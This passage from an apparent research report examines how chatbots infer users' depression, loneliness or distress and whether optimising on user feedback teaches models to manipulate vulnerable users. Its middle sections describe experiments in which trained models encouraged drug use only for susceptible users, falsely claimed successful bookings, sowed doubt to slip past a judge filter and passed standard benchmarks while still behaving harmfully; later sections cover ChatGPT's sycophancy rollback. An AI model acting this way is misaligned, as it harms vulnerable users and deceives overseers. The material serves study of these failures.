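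Some earlier results look much better. Khandode and colleagues cite a speech study that identified very lonely people with 95.6% accuracy, but its participants answered structured questions about daily life. *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026) cites a text classifier that was right 78% of the time. It judged whether a text expresses loneliness, which is easier than judging whether its author is lonely, since many lonely people never mention it. Smartphone use can also provide evidence without speech or text. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) gave a language model summaries of students' smartphone use and asked it to guess their answers to the UCLA Loneliness Scale.

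### How a working classifier is built

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of EmoClassifiersV1, which OpenAI has run on millions of conversations. A language model answers 25 questions about each conversation with yes, no or unsure, so that no employee has to read the conversation.

Five top-level classifiers check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and potential dependence on the chatbot. Twenty sub-classifiers check for more specific behaviour. Twelve cover the user's messages (such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional talk), six cover the chatbot's (such as whether it calls the user "honey"), and two cover exchanges between them (such as the chatbot accepting the title of girlfriend). Each sub-classifier is linked to one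 or more top-level classifiers and runs only if at least one of them returns a yes. Otherwise the system records a no without running it. This saves a lot of computation because most conversations contain little emotion, but the second stage can't catch a troubled conversation that the first stage misses.

The original version of the second stage checks each message separately, and a single yes marks the whole conversation. Long conversations therefore collect false positives. If a sub-classifier wrongly says yes to 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly mark 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested a correction. Where *m* of a conversation's *N* messages set off the classifier, they calculate the chance that a random sample of *K* messages would include at least one of them:

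score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one message in a hundred is flagged and each sample has ten messages, the corrected score is 0.1 instead of 1. The correction narrows the gap between the heaviest and light users, but the heaviest users still trigger the classifiers more. The main results use the uncorrected scores. For its analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI instead had the model judge each conversation in one pass.

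OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and has not published the error rates. Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often, as did participants in a month-long trial who had been lonelier at the start. The classifiers therefore detect some real differences between users on average. Neither comparison shows what share of lonely people the loneliness classifier finds, or how often the people it flags are lonely. Phang and colleagues present the output as descriptive statistics, which is a fair use of it because a comparison between groups can be valid despite many individual mistakes, if they are equally common in both groups. The same mistakes would make decisions about individual users unreliable.

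### OpenAI's estimates of acute distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first of these estimates for the whole user base.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
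| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.07% that the second International AI Safety Report gives for users in acute crisis therefore covers only psychosis and mania. The categories overlap, so adding their percentages would count some people twice. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

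To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that might change significantly, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, which matter a great deal for states this rare. If the company had counted everyone its system flagged, wrongly flagging one healthy user in a thousand would by itself have produced an estimate of about 0.1%, higher than the figure it reported for psychosis and mania. Either the system wrongly flags fewer users than that or OpenAI corrected for the errors, and it has not explained which. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

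### Why most alarms about rare states are false

Suppose that 0.15% of a chatbot's one million users are in a certain state of distress, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people in distress. It also wrongly flags 9,985 people, 1% of the other 998,500. Only about 12% of its 11,335 alarms are right. The next table shows results for higher specificities, with sensitivity still at 90%.

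| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

None of the depression or loneliness detectors above comes close to the performance in even the first row of the table. Checking users every week would add to the false alarms. At 99% specificity, if errors were random, about 41% of users who were never in distress would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the false alarms would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists, nurses and anyone worried about a suicidal friend.

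*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 behaviours that can indicate emotional overreliance on companion chatbots, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified or becoming distressed when it seems indifferent. Human annotators marked these behaviours in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. The researchers then tested how well three open language models could detect the behaviours, and found at least one satisfactory set-up for 12 of the 14. The criteria included an F1 score of at least 0.70, where F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of cases found). No set-up was satisfactory for compulsive return, which annotators had marked only once, or for having no need to talk to others, which they had marked five times.

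Those scores come from test sets with one positive example for every four negatives, which made the behaviours comparable but far more common than in real chats. Deferring to the chatbot's emotional judgement, for example, appeared in 87 of 12,726 user messages. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on the test sets, close to the best result for this behaviour, would wrongly flag 2.5% of the negatives. At that rate, it would make 78 correct flags and 316 wrong ones across all 12,726 messages, and its precision would fall to about 20%. The real figure might be higher, because half of the test negatives were deliberately difficult. It might also be lower, because the researchers chose the best of many set-ups on the same data. Their models could also read up to five messages after the one in question, which a live detector could not do.

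Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of prevalence and do not treat a detected behaviour as proof of harm. The most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, was also the hardest of the twelve to detect, perhaps because it resembles ordinary friendly talk. The researchers recommend acting on patterns that recur and combine, which would also filter out some chance errors.

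The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If the chatbot only becomes gentler and asks how the user is, 1,350 people in distress receive kindness they need, and 9,985 others receive it unnecessarily. That seems worthwhile even though only 12% of the people flagged are in distress, but Sehgal and colleagues warn that users may start to dismiss helpline notices that appear at every mention of health. If each alarm brings a call to the police, officers visit about seven people who are not in distress for every one who is. A call to a parent may reveal to a hostile family what a teenager had told nobody else. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes response.

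A company can add a second check before it takes a drastic step. Suppose a human reviewer or a slower model confirms 90% of the true alarms and rejects 95% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 true alarms and 499 false ones, so 71% of the remaining alarms are correct, but the system now misses 285 people in distress instead of 150. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and convincing fiction may fool both. Human review also means that a stranger reads thousands of private conversations, most of them from people who were in no danger.

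### The same signal can guide persuasion

A chatbot that infers a user is lonely tonight could suggest ringing a friend, but a company could also use that inference to decide when to send a message saying that the companion misses them. Phang and colleagues call the harmful version "social reward hacking", in which a model uses emotional cues to exploit a user's state for its own goals, and they admit that it can be hard to distinguish from support. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could reuse signals of overreliance for personalisation or to increase engagement.

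Persuasion also needs much less accuracy than protection. Sehgal and colleagues rightly judge their predictor too weak for screening, because it is wrong about two thirds of the people it flags. But the people it flagged were still about a third more likely than average to have a high depression score. That may already be accurate enough for a company choosing whom to send a sales notification, since it loses almost nothing when it guesses wrong.

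A company can and should keep safety flags away from its marketing and product-testing teams, but the chatbot still reads the words that may signal depression. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone carried some information about the user's depression score, probably for the innocent reason that people with more symptoms raise different topics. Even so, this means a system can respond differently to depressed users without anyone having built a depression detector.

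These inferences are information about people's health. Tieleman and colleagues do not share their conversations and scores with other researchers because they contain sensitive personal health information. A PHQ-9 score estimated by a model is no less sensitive than one from a completed form. In one respect it is worse, because the user never agreed to answer the questions and may be unable to correct the score because they don't know it exists.

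## Training experiments: can optimisation learn to single out vulnerable users?

Training a chatbot to please users might teach it to exploit those who show signs of depression or loneliness. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use, theft and other harmful behaviour when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, a model learned to give them to those users and to treat everyone else normally.

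AI companies have usually trained their models on ratings from paid annotators. The model has no information about these annotators, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's rating comes with that user's conversation, and often with notes from earlier ones, so a model trained on user ratings can learn which tricks work on which users.

### How a thumbs up changes a model

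The best-known training methods need pairs of replies to the same message and a judgement about which is better. Users rarely provide such comparisons. If they give feedback at all, they usually click thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this kind of data, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation. It is named after the two psychologists whose theory of how people judge gains and losses it borrows.

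For a reply *y* in a conversation *x*, KTO measures how far training has moved the model:

r = log [ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives this reply, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability for a frozen copy from before training. If training has not changed the probability, r is 0. If the reply has become twice as likely, r is about 0.69. KTO then gives each rated reply a value:

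- after a thumbs up, v = λ₁ σ(β(r − z))
- after a thumbs down, v = λ₂ σ(β(z − r))

Here z is the average shift across the model's replies, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Training raises v by making liked replies more probable and disliked ones less probable. Because the curve flattens at both ends, shifting a reply further when it has already moved a long way raises v only a little, and β sets how soon the flattening begins. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let a developer compensate when one kind of rating is rarer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could match a leading pair-based method with up to 90% fewer examples of good replies.

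The formula has no term for the user's welfare. Since *x* includes everything the model has read about the user, training can make the same reply more likely for one person and less likely for another.

Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, using KTO. In each round, the model talked to thousands of users simulated by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations took place in four environments.

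| Environment | Situation | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or social isolation | Approval of the harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails, which the user cannot see | Not hearing about errors | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
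| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Replies in conversations where they tried it and had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | A user with firm views asks about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

When all the simulated users rewarded harm, the model's behaviour got worse within a few rounds. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed.

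### When only 2% of users reward harm

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful means can win positive feedback from them. Assuming that everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot is gameable is unrealistic, since many people want help to stop drinking and would resent encouragement to continue. The researchers therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two kinds with the same range of problems. Notes at the start of each conversation, which stood in for the chatbot's memory, described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The rating model's instructions also differed. In the overspending conversations, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, while the others wanted it to tell them to stop.

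The model learned to distinguish gameable users from other users. In a forum post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers report that gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share of the population.

One comparison meets the strict definition of differential treatment because the two users' histories and messages were identical, and only the character traits in the notes differed. Each user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of using it to get through his shifts. A model trained with 10% gameable users told the user described as dependent to take the drug, and offered the other help to get through the week without it. The starting model almost never behaved harmfully in this environment, so the training must have produced the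 difference.

In some tests, the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before it replied, and it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. When the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him, one trace read "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Williams and colleagues caution that the traces may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. The traces still suggest that a developer who looks only for openly malicious reasoning would miss most of the problem.

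Williams and colleagues define gameable users by the replies they reward, not by age, depression or loneliness. The definition includes a cheerful woman who wants praise for her gambling and excludes a depressed man who wants honest advice. The experiment therefore applies to adolescents, depressed people and lonely people only to the extent that belonging to one of these groups predicts which replies a person rewards, and Williams and colleagues did not measure that.

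### When targeting pays

A calculation shows why training might produce this behaviour and what it would need to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful reply earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, while an honest reply earns 0 from a gameable user and +1 from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rewards are as follows:

| The model's behaviour | Calculation | Average reward |
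|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 | 0.98 |
| Always harmful | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) | −0.96 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1 | 1.00 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.02 compared with honesty, so a developer watching that average would hardly notice it. But in conversations with gameable users, the harmful reply scores a full point higher, and KTO can learn from those conversations separately because its updates depend on what the model has read.

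In practice the model cannot identify gameable users with certainty. If a user has probability *q* of being gameable, the average reward is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 for a harmful reply and 1 − *q* for an honest one. The harmful reply has the higher average reward only when *q* is above two thirds, or odds above 2 to 1. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so evidence in the conversation has to raise them about 98-fold. That requires cues that are about 98 times as common among gameable users as among others.

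The notes in the main experiment provided such cues easily because the researchers had gullible traits written only into the notes of gameable users. Ordinary conversation gives much weaker evidence. The depression model built for the chatbot Ash flagged 92% of users with high depression scores and 36% of the rest, so its flag is only about 2.6 times as common among high scorers. For the best predictor based on language in general ChatGPT histories, the ratio is about 1.5. Even the hypothetical distress detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a ratio of only 90. These systems are meant to detect depression or distress, not gameability, but they give an idea of how much a user's words reveal.

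Weak cues can add up. If five independent cues were each three times as common among gameable users as among other users, seeing all five would multiply the odds that a user is gameable by 243. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation could collect that many. But real cues overlap. Someone who writes at 3 a.m. about having no friends probably also uses "I" a lot, so seeing both cues raises the odds by less than it would if they were independent.

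The required strength falls quickly as gameable users become more common:

| Share of gameable users | How many times as common the cues must be |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 25% | 6 |
| 50% | 2 |

It also depends on how much other users dislike the behaviour. Suppose the reply is mild flattery instead of encouragement to take drugs, and other users give it a score of 0.8, compared with 1 for an honest reply. Gameable users still give flattery 1 and honesty 0. Flattery has the higher expected score once the probability that the user is gameable exceeds one-sixth. If 2% of users are gameable, the cues need to be only about ten times as common among gameable users as among others. If other users like flattery as much as honesty, flattery has the higher expected score even without cues.

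By this reasoning, a real product trained on user ratings is much more likely to learn to flatter than to recommend methamphetamine, and more likely to flatter everyone than to single out a few users. Any extra harm to vulnerable users would then occur because they are more susceptible, not because the model treats them differently.

### When the notes do not describe the user as gullible

Williams and colleagues also worried that the word "gullible" made the task too easy, so they ran four further tests in which they hid or replaced the cue. Half of the users in these tests were gameable.

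In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to harm the users who liked red. A model can therefore learn to target people by a trait unrelated to vulnerability, if that trait correlates with the ratings they give. The model also learned faster than in the original version. Williams and colleagues suggest that, in the original, describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model try harmful replies less often at first.

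Two tests removed the notes altogether. When the user's first message made it fairly clear what they wanted to hear, the model again learned faster than in the original version. When the messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled after one message but had no trouble after two.

In the most demanding test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. If half of all users were gameable, 79% of those harmed would be gameable. If only 2% were gameable, the same behaviour would harm 15 gameable users and 196 others per thousand users. Under the illustrative rewards, the model would then lose far more reward than it gained, so further training should make it more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the percentages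 to change with the share of gameable users. The model might reserve harmful replies for the few people whose responses most clearly showed that they were gameable, or it might stop giving such replies.

The study shows that training can produce a model that targets vulnerable users when they are 2% of all users and give obvious cues, or when they are half of all users and give faint ones. It did not test a small minority who give faint cues, which is probably the usual case for real chatbots.

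In the forum post, the researchers suggest that gameable users' small share might not protect anyone, because the number of examples from them matters more than their share. A language model can likewise learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have plenty of examples even from a tiny minority. This is a good answer to the worry that so few people would have no effect on training. But it doesn't help the model distinguish these users from others, and if it can't do that, the reward still favours honesty.

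### Safeguards that failed, and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples came from two public collections in which people had judged replies for harmlessness.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. For the judge, they tried a short prompt, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they kept the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking-assistance task, filtering backfired. The model stopped lying about successful bookings, which a user would eventually discover, and learned instead to raise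 doubts about the trip, which is harder to detect. The judge did not filter out these conversations, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the booking tool's errors.

In therapy-talk the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, and by the end it was rejecting almost all of the model's conversations, but the model had still learned the behaviour. According to the forum post, slightly worse replies that were mild enough to pass earned slightly higher ratings than good ones, and the model extrapolated from that difference. If this is right, a developer must not only remove harmful examples but also ensure that the remaining ratings don't favour the more harmful of two replies that pass the judge, which is much harder to guarantee. A judge that blocks replies before they reach users would have worked fairly well in therapy-talk and political-questions, because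 the harm there was easy to recognise.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later reused the therapy, advice and political environments, again with gameable simulated users. It found that safety training reduced the harm from this kind of optimisation in some environments and increased it in others, depending on how the environment was designed. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard that helped in one kind of conversation will help in another.

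Standard tests would not have revealed the problem to the developer either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. The first sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and the second tests whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. In the toxicity benchmark, the model completes unfinished sentences. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data made some harmful models score better than the original.

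The benchmarks missed the harm because their questions don't seem to come from a gameable user. In security research, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular cue, and here ordinary training created one without an attacker. Replying to a reader of the post, one of the researchers guessed that the benchmarks would show much more sycophancy and toxicity if each question included the description of a gameable user. Developers can run such a test on cues they already suspect, but they would have had no reason to suspect the colour red.

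### Simulated people and small models

The main objection to the study is that no real person took part. A language model decided what users would like, under instructions to reward harm. Some situations were also contrived, since the booking tool always failed and simulated users who tried something harmful always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues accept this but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Testing harmful advice about addiction on real users would also be unethical and expensive. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions.

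They also reply that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users rewards harmful answers. Such users surely exist, because people like to hear that they are right and rate an answer before they see its consequences. But this doesn't show whether a chatbot could recognise those users from what they write.

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in these too, with less tuning of the set-up. This weakens the objection that the results depend on the original model's small size. However, the reported Gemma results cover the four environments and not the mix with 2% gameable users, so the evidence for targeting comes from one small model from 2024. Current models are far more capable and should be better at reading subtle cues, which would make targeting easier, but they may also recognise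 harmful advice more reliably and try it less often during training. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

The conversations were also very short, with one or two chatbot replies. Carroll and colleagues argue that optimisation over many steps leaves more scope for manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Slow manipulation over weeks, which critics of companion chatbots mostly fear, therefore remains untested in this line of work.

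Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found a related result without using rewards from users. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they trained five language models to write more warmly, then tested them on tasks where mistakes are dangerous. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, particularly when the user's message expressed sadness.

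For depressed and lonely users, this may be the more worrying finding. Sadness is a common and visible cue, and the warm models responded to it without having learned that sad people give better ratings. A company could therefore cause its chatbot to treat sad users differently just by making it warmer. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not how it affected anyone. Measuring those effects requires trials with people, such as one that used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, to vary how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user.

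### What companies have trained on

Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, has been unusually open about its methods. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, on whether Chai's users kept talking after a reply, whether they asked for a different one, and how many stars they gave. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. The chatbot then generated several candidate replies each time, four in the early tests, and sent the highest-scoring one.

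Using a reward model to choose among the chatbot's replies lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30% in tests on groups of 10,000 new users. Irvine and colleagues aimed to raise retention, but they did not train the reward model on it directly. The underlying chatbot did not change. The reward model could still have favoured different replies for different people, because it read the recent conversation as well as each candidate reply. The study judged success only by conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention. The system used GPT-J, which is long obsolete, so the study is evidence of what a companion company chose to optimise in 2023, not of how its product behaves now.

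Meta went further and changed the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. They combined this with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions.

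| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The optimised models became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where one would expect to find lonely people. Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user, so the study does not show whether the models treated vulnerable people differently or affected them more.

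The experiment that rewarded a model for hearts from users supports some of the simulated experiments' findings. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped. The hearts reward also tended to conflict with the safety reward. But the model mainly learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye, sometimes in every message, rather than by keeping lonely people talking, because users often give a heart as they leave. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The behaviour that training produces depends on the exact signal, and rewarding approval doesn't necessarily lengthen conversations.

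In the best-known failure, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and because several changes were made at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

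OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem, as the benchmarks did in the simulated experiments. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small test liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the user data were favourable. Using product testing to make that decision was also a form of optimisation.

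Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update singled anyone out. It fits the case in the calculation where most people like flattery, so optimisation doesn't require the model to tell users apart. OpenAI did find that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, which points towards some personal treatment, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, but it did not promise to stop training on user feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" instead. This would be an improvement if the company asks people months later whether the chatbot has been good for them, but it could make matters worse if the company measures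 satisfaction by whether they come back. Han and colleagues count retention among their measures of satisfaction, and chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. A lonely person who has become dependent on a chatbot would also come back, and would therefore be counted as highly satisfied.

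## Surveys: who uses these systems and who runs into trouble

Researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of people because retention figures do not measure how users are doing. The answers are fairly good evidence of who uses these systems, but much weaker evidence of whether the use does harm.

### Adolescents

Robb and Mann surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen a companion over a real person for a serious conversation.

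The 72% is higher than the 64% of teenagers who used chatbots of any kind in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, which surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages that autumn. Companions are one kind of chatbot, so the two surveys evidently counted different things. The 72% also includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, so the daily figure is a better guide to how many have an ongoing relationship with one.

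Surveys that ask about emotional support produce lower and more consistent figures. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked about mental health advice and included people up to 21 in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a national survey by the Rithm Project. The figures for adults come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) and *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

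| Survey | Respondents in the United States | What they used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Emotional or mental health support from a companion | 12% |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Rithm Project | Teenagers | Personal and relational support | 18% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21, November 2025 | Mental health advice from a chatbot | 19% |
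| Pew Research Center | Adults under 30, February 2026 | Emotional support from a chatbot | about 20% |
| Pew Research Center | All adults, February 2026 | Emotional support from a chatbot | about 10% |

Adolescents are hardly over-represented in these figures. Pew's 12% for teenagers has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so it is compatible with the 10% for all adults. Young adults stand out much more. McBain and colleagues found the same pattern in their sample, where the odds of using chatbots for mental health advice were 3.65 times as high among 18- to 21-year-olds as among 12- to 14-year-olds. The case for special protection of adolescents therefore has to rest on greater susceptibility, or on the general duty to protect children, rather than on their numbers.

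The surveys may undercount teenage users, though. Pew's polling firm recruited teenagers through their parents, and 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice told McBain and colleagues that nobody else knew. Someone who hides this at home may also hide it in a survey that a parent signed them up for. The 2025 figures are probably already out of date too, because the Washington Times (2026) reports that the share seeking such advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year.

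Of the young people who had sought advice, 92% rated it somewhat or very helpful, but they might rate a chatbot just as highly if it told them whatever they wanted to hear.

### Depression

McBain and colleagues found that young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times higher odds of asking a chatbot for advice than those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). If 17% of those who had not talked to a doctor asked a chatbot, about 28% of those who had would do so. Talking to a doctor is a rough measure of depression, because it also depends on having access to a doctor and being willing to talk. The result does suggest that many of these young people were using chatbots alongside medical care rather than in place of it.

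The largest study of adults is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025, of whom 10.3% used generative AI every day (Malay Mail, 2026). Daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If 20% of a comparison group were depressed, for example, 30% higher odds would mean that about 25% of daily users were. The association was strongest among people aged 25 to 64 and those who used AI mainly for personal purposes, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms*.

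The sample came from an internet survey that did not select people at random, so the 10.3% may not hold for the whole country. A bigger problem is that the survey measured AI use and mood at the same time, so it cannot distinguish between several explanations. AI use may have made people depressed, depressed people may have turned to AI (reverse causation), or an event such as losing a job may have left people both depressed and with more time to use AI.

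In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), Perlis and colleagues analysed survey data as though they came from an experiment. They weighted the data to make the groups more comparable, then compared the later PHQ-9 depression scores of people who used AI at least several times a week with those of everyone else. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on average (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The interval includes zero, so the study detected no effect. An average worsening of more than about 0.6 points on the 27-point scale is unlikely given this result.

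The researchers also used a machine-learning method to search for subgroups in which the effect differs, which is close to testing whether some people are more susceptible. They found no such subgroups. But only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first survey took part again, and about 15% of the original participants were frequent users. If frequent users returned at the same rate as others, the analysis included fewer than 500 of them, and far fewer who were also depressed. Perlis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people. Their measure also does not distinguish people who use ChatGPT to write spreadsheet formulas from people who confide in it every night.

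### Loneliness

The 90% loneliness rate among students who used a companion, against 53% in comparable student populations, comes from a survey of 1,006 Replika users by Maples and colleagues (2024), which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises. Taken at face value, the gap would make a lonely student about eight times as likely to use Replika as a student who was not lonely:

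(0.90 / 0.53) / (0.10 / 0.47) ≈ 8

Some of that gap may come from different cut-offs for loneliness, and some from which users agree to answer a questionnaire, but only a large error would remove it altogether. The gap does not show whether loneliness led students to Replika or Replika made them lonelier. The first would be self-selection, meaning that people who choose to use a companion already differ from those who don't.

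Thirty of the students, or 3%, wrote in answer to open questions that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They were more likely to be depressed than the other users. Their reports should be taken seriously, and because nobody asked about this directly, others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. But the survey could reach only people who were alive and still involved enough with Replika to answer, so anyone the app had made worse was less likely to be included. The survey also had no comparison group from which to estimate what the thirty would have done without Replika.

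People in difficulty may use general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of Replika with users of ChatGPT and reports a surprising overlap in their personality and mental health profiles.

### What Character.AI users say they want, and what they do

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. (Stanford HAI's account of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), gives 244 donors.) The study can show which users go to Character.AI for company, but not whether lonely people are over-represented there, because everyone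 in the sample was a user.

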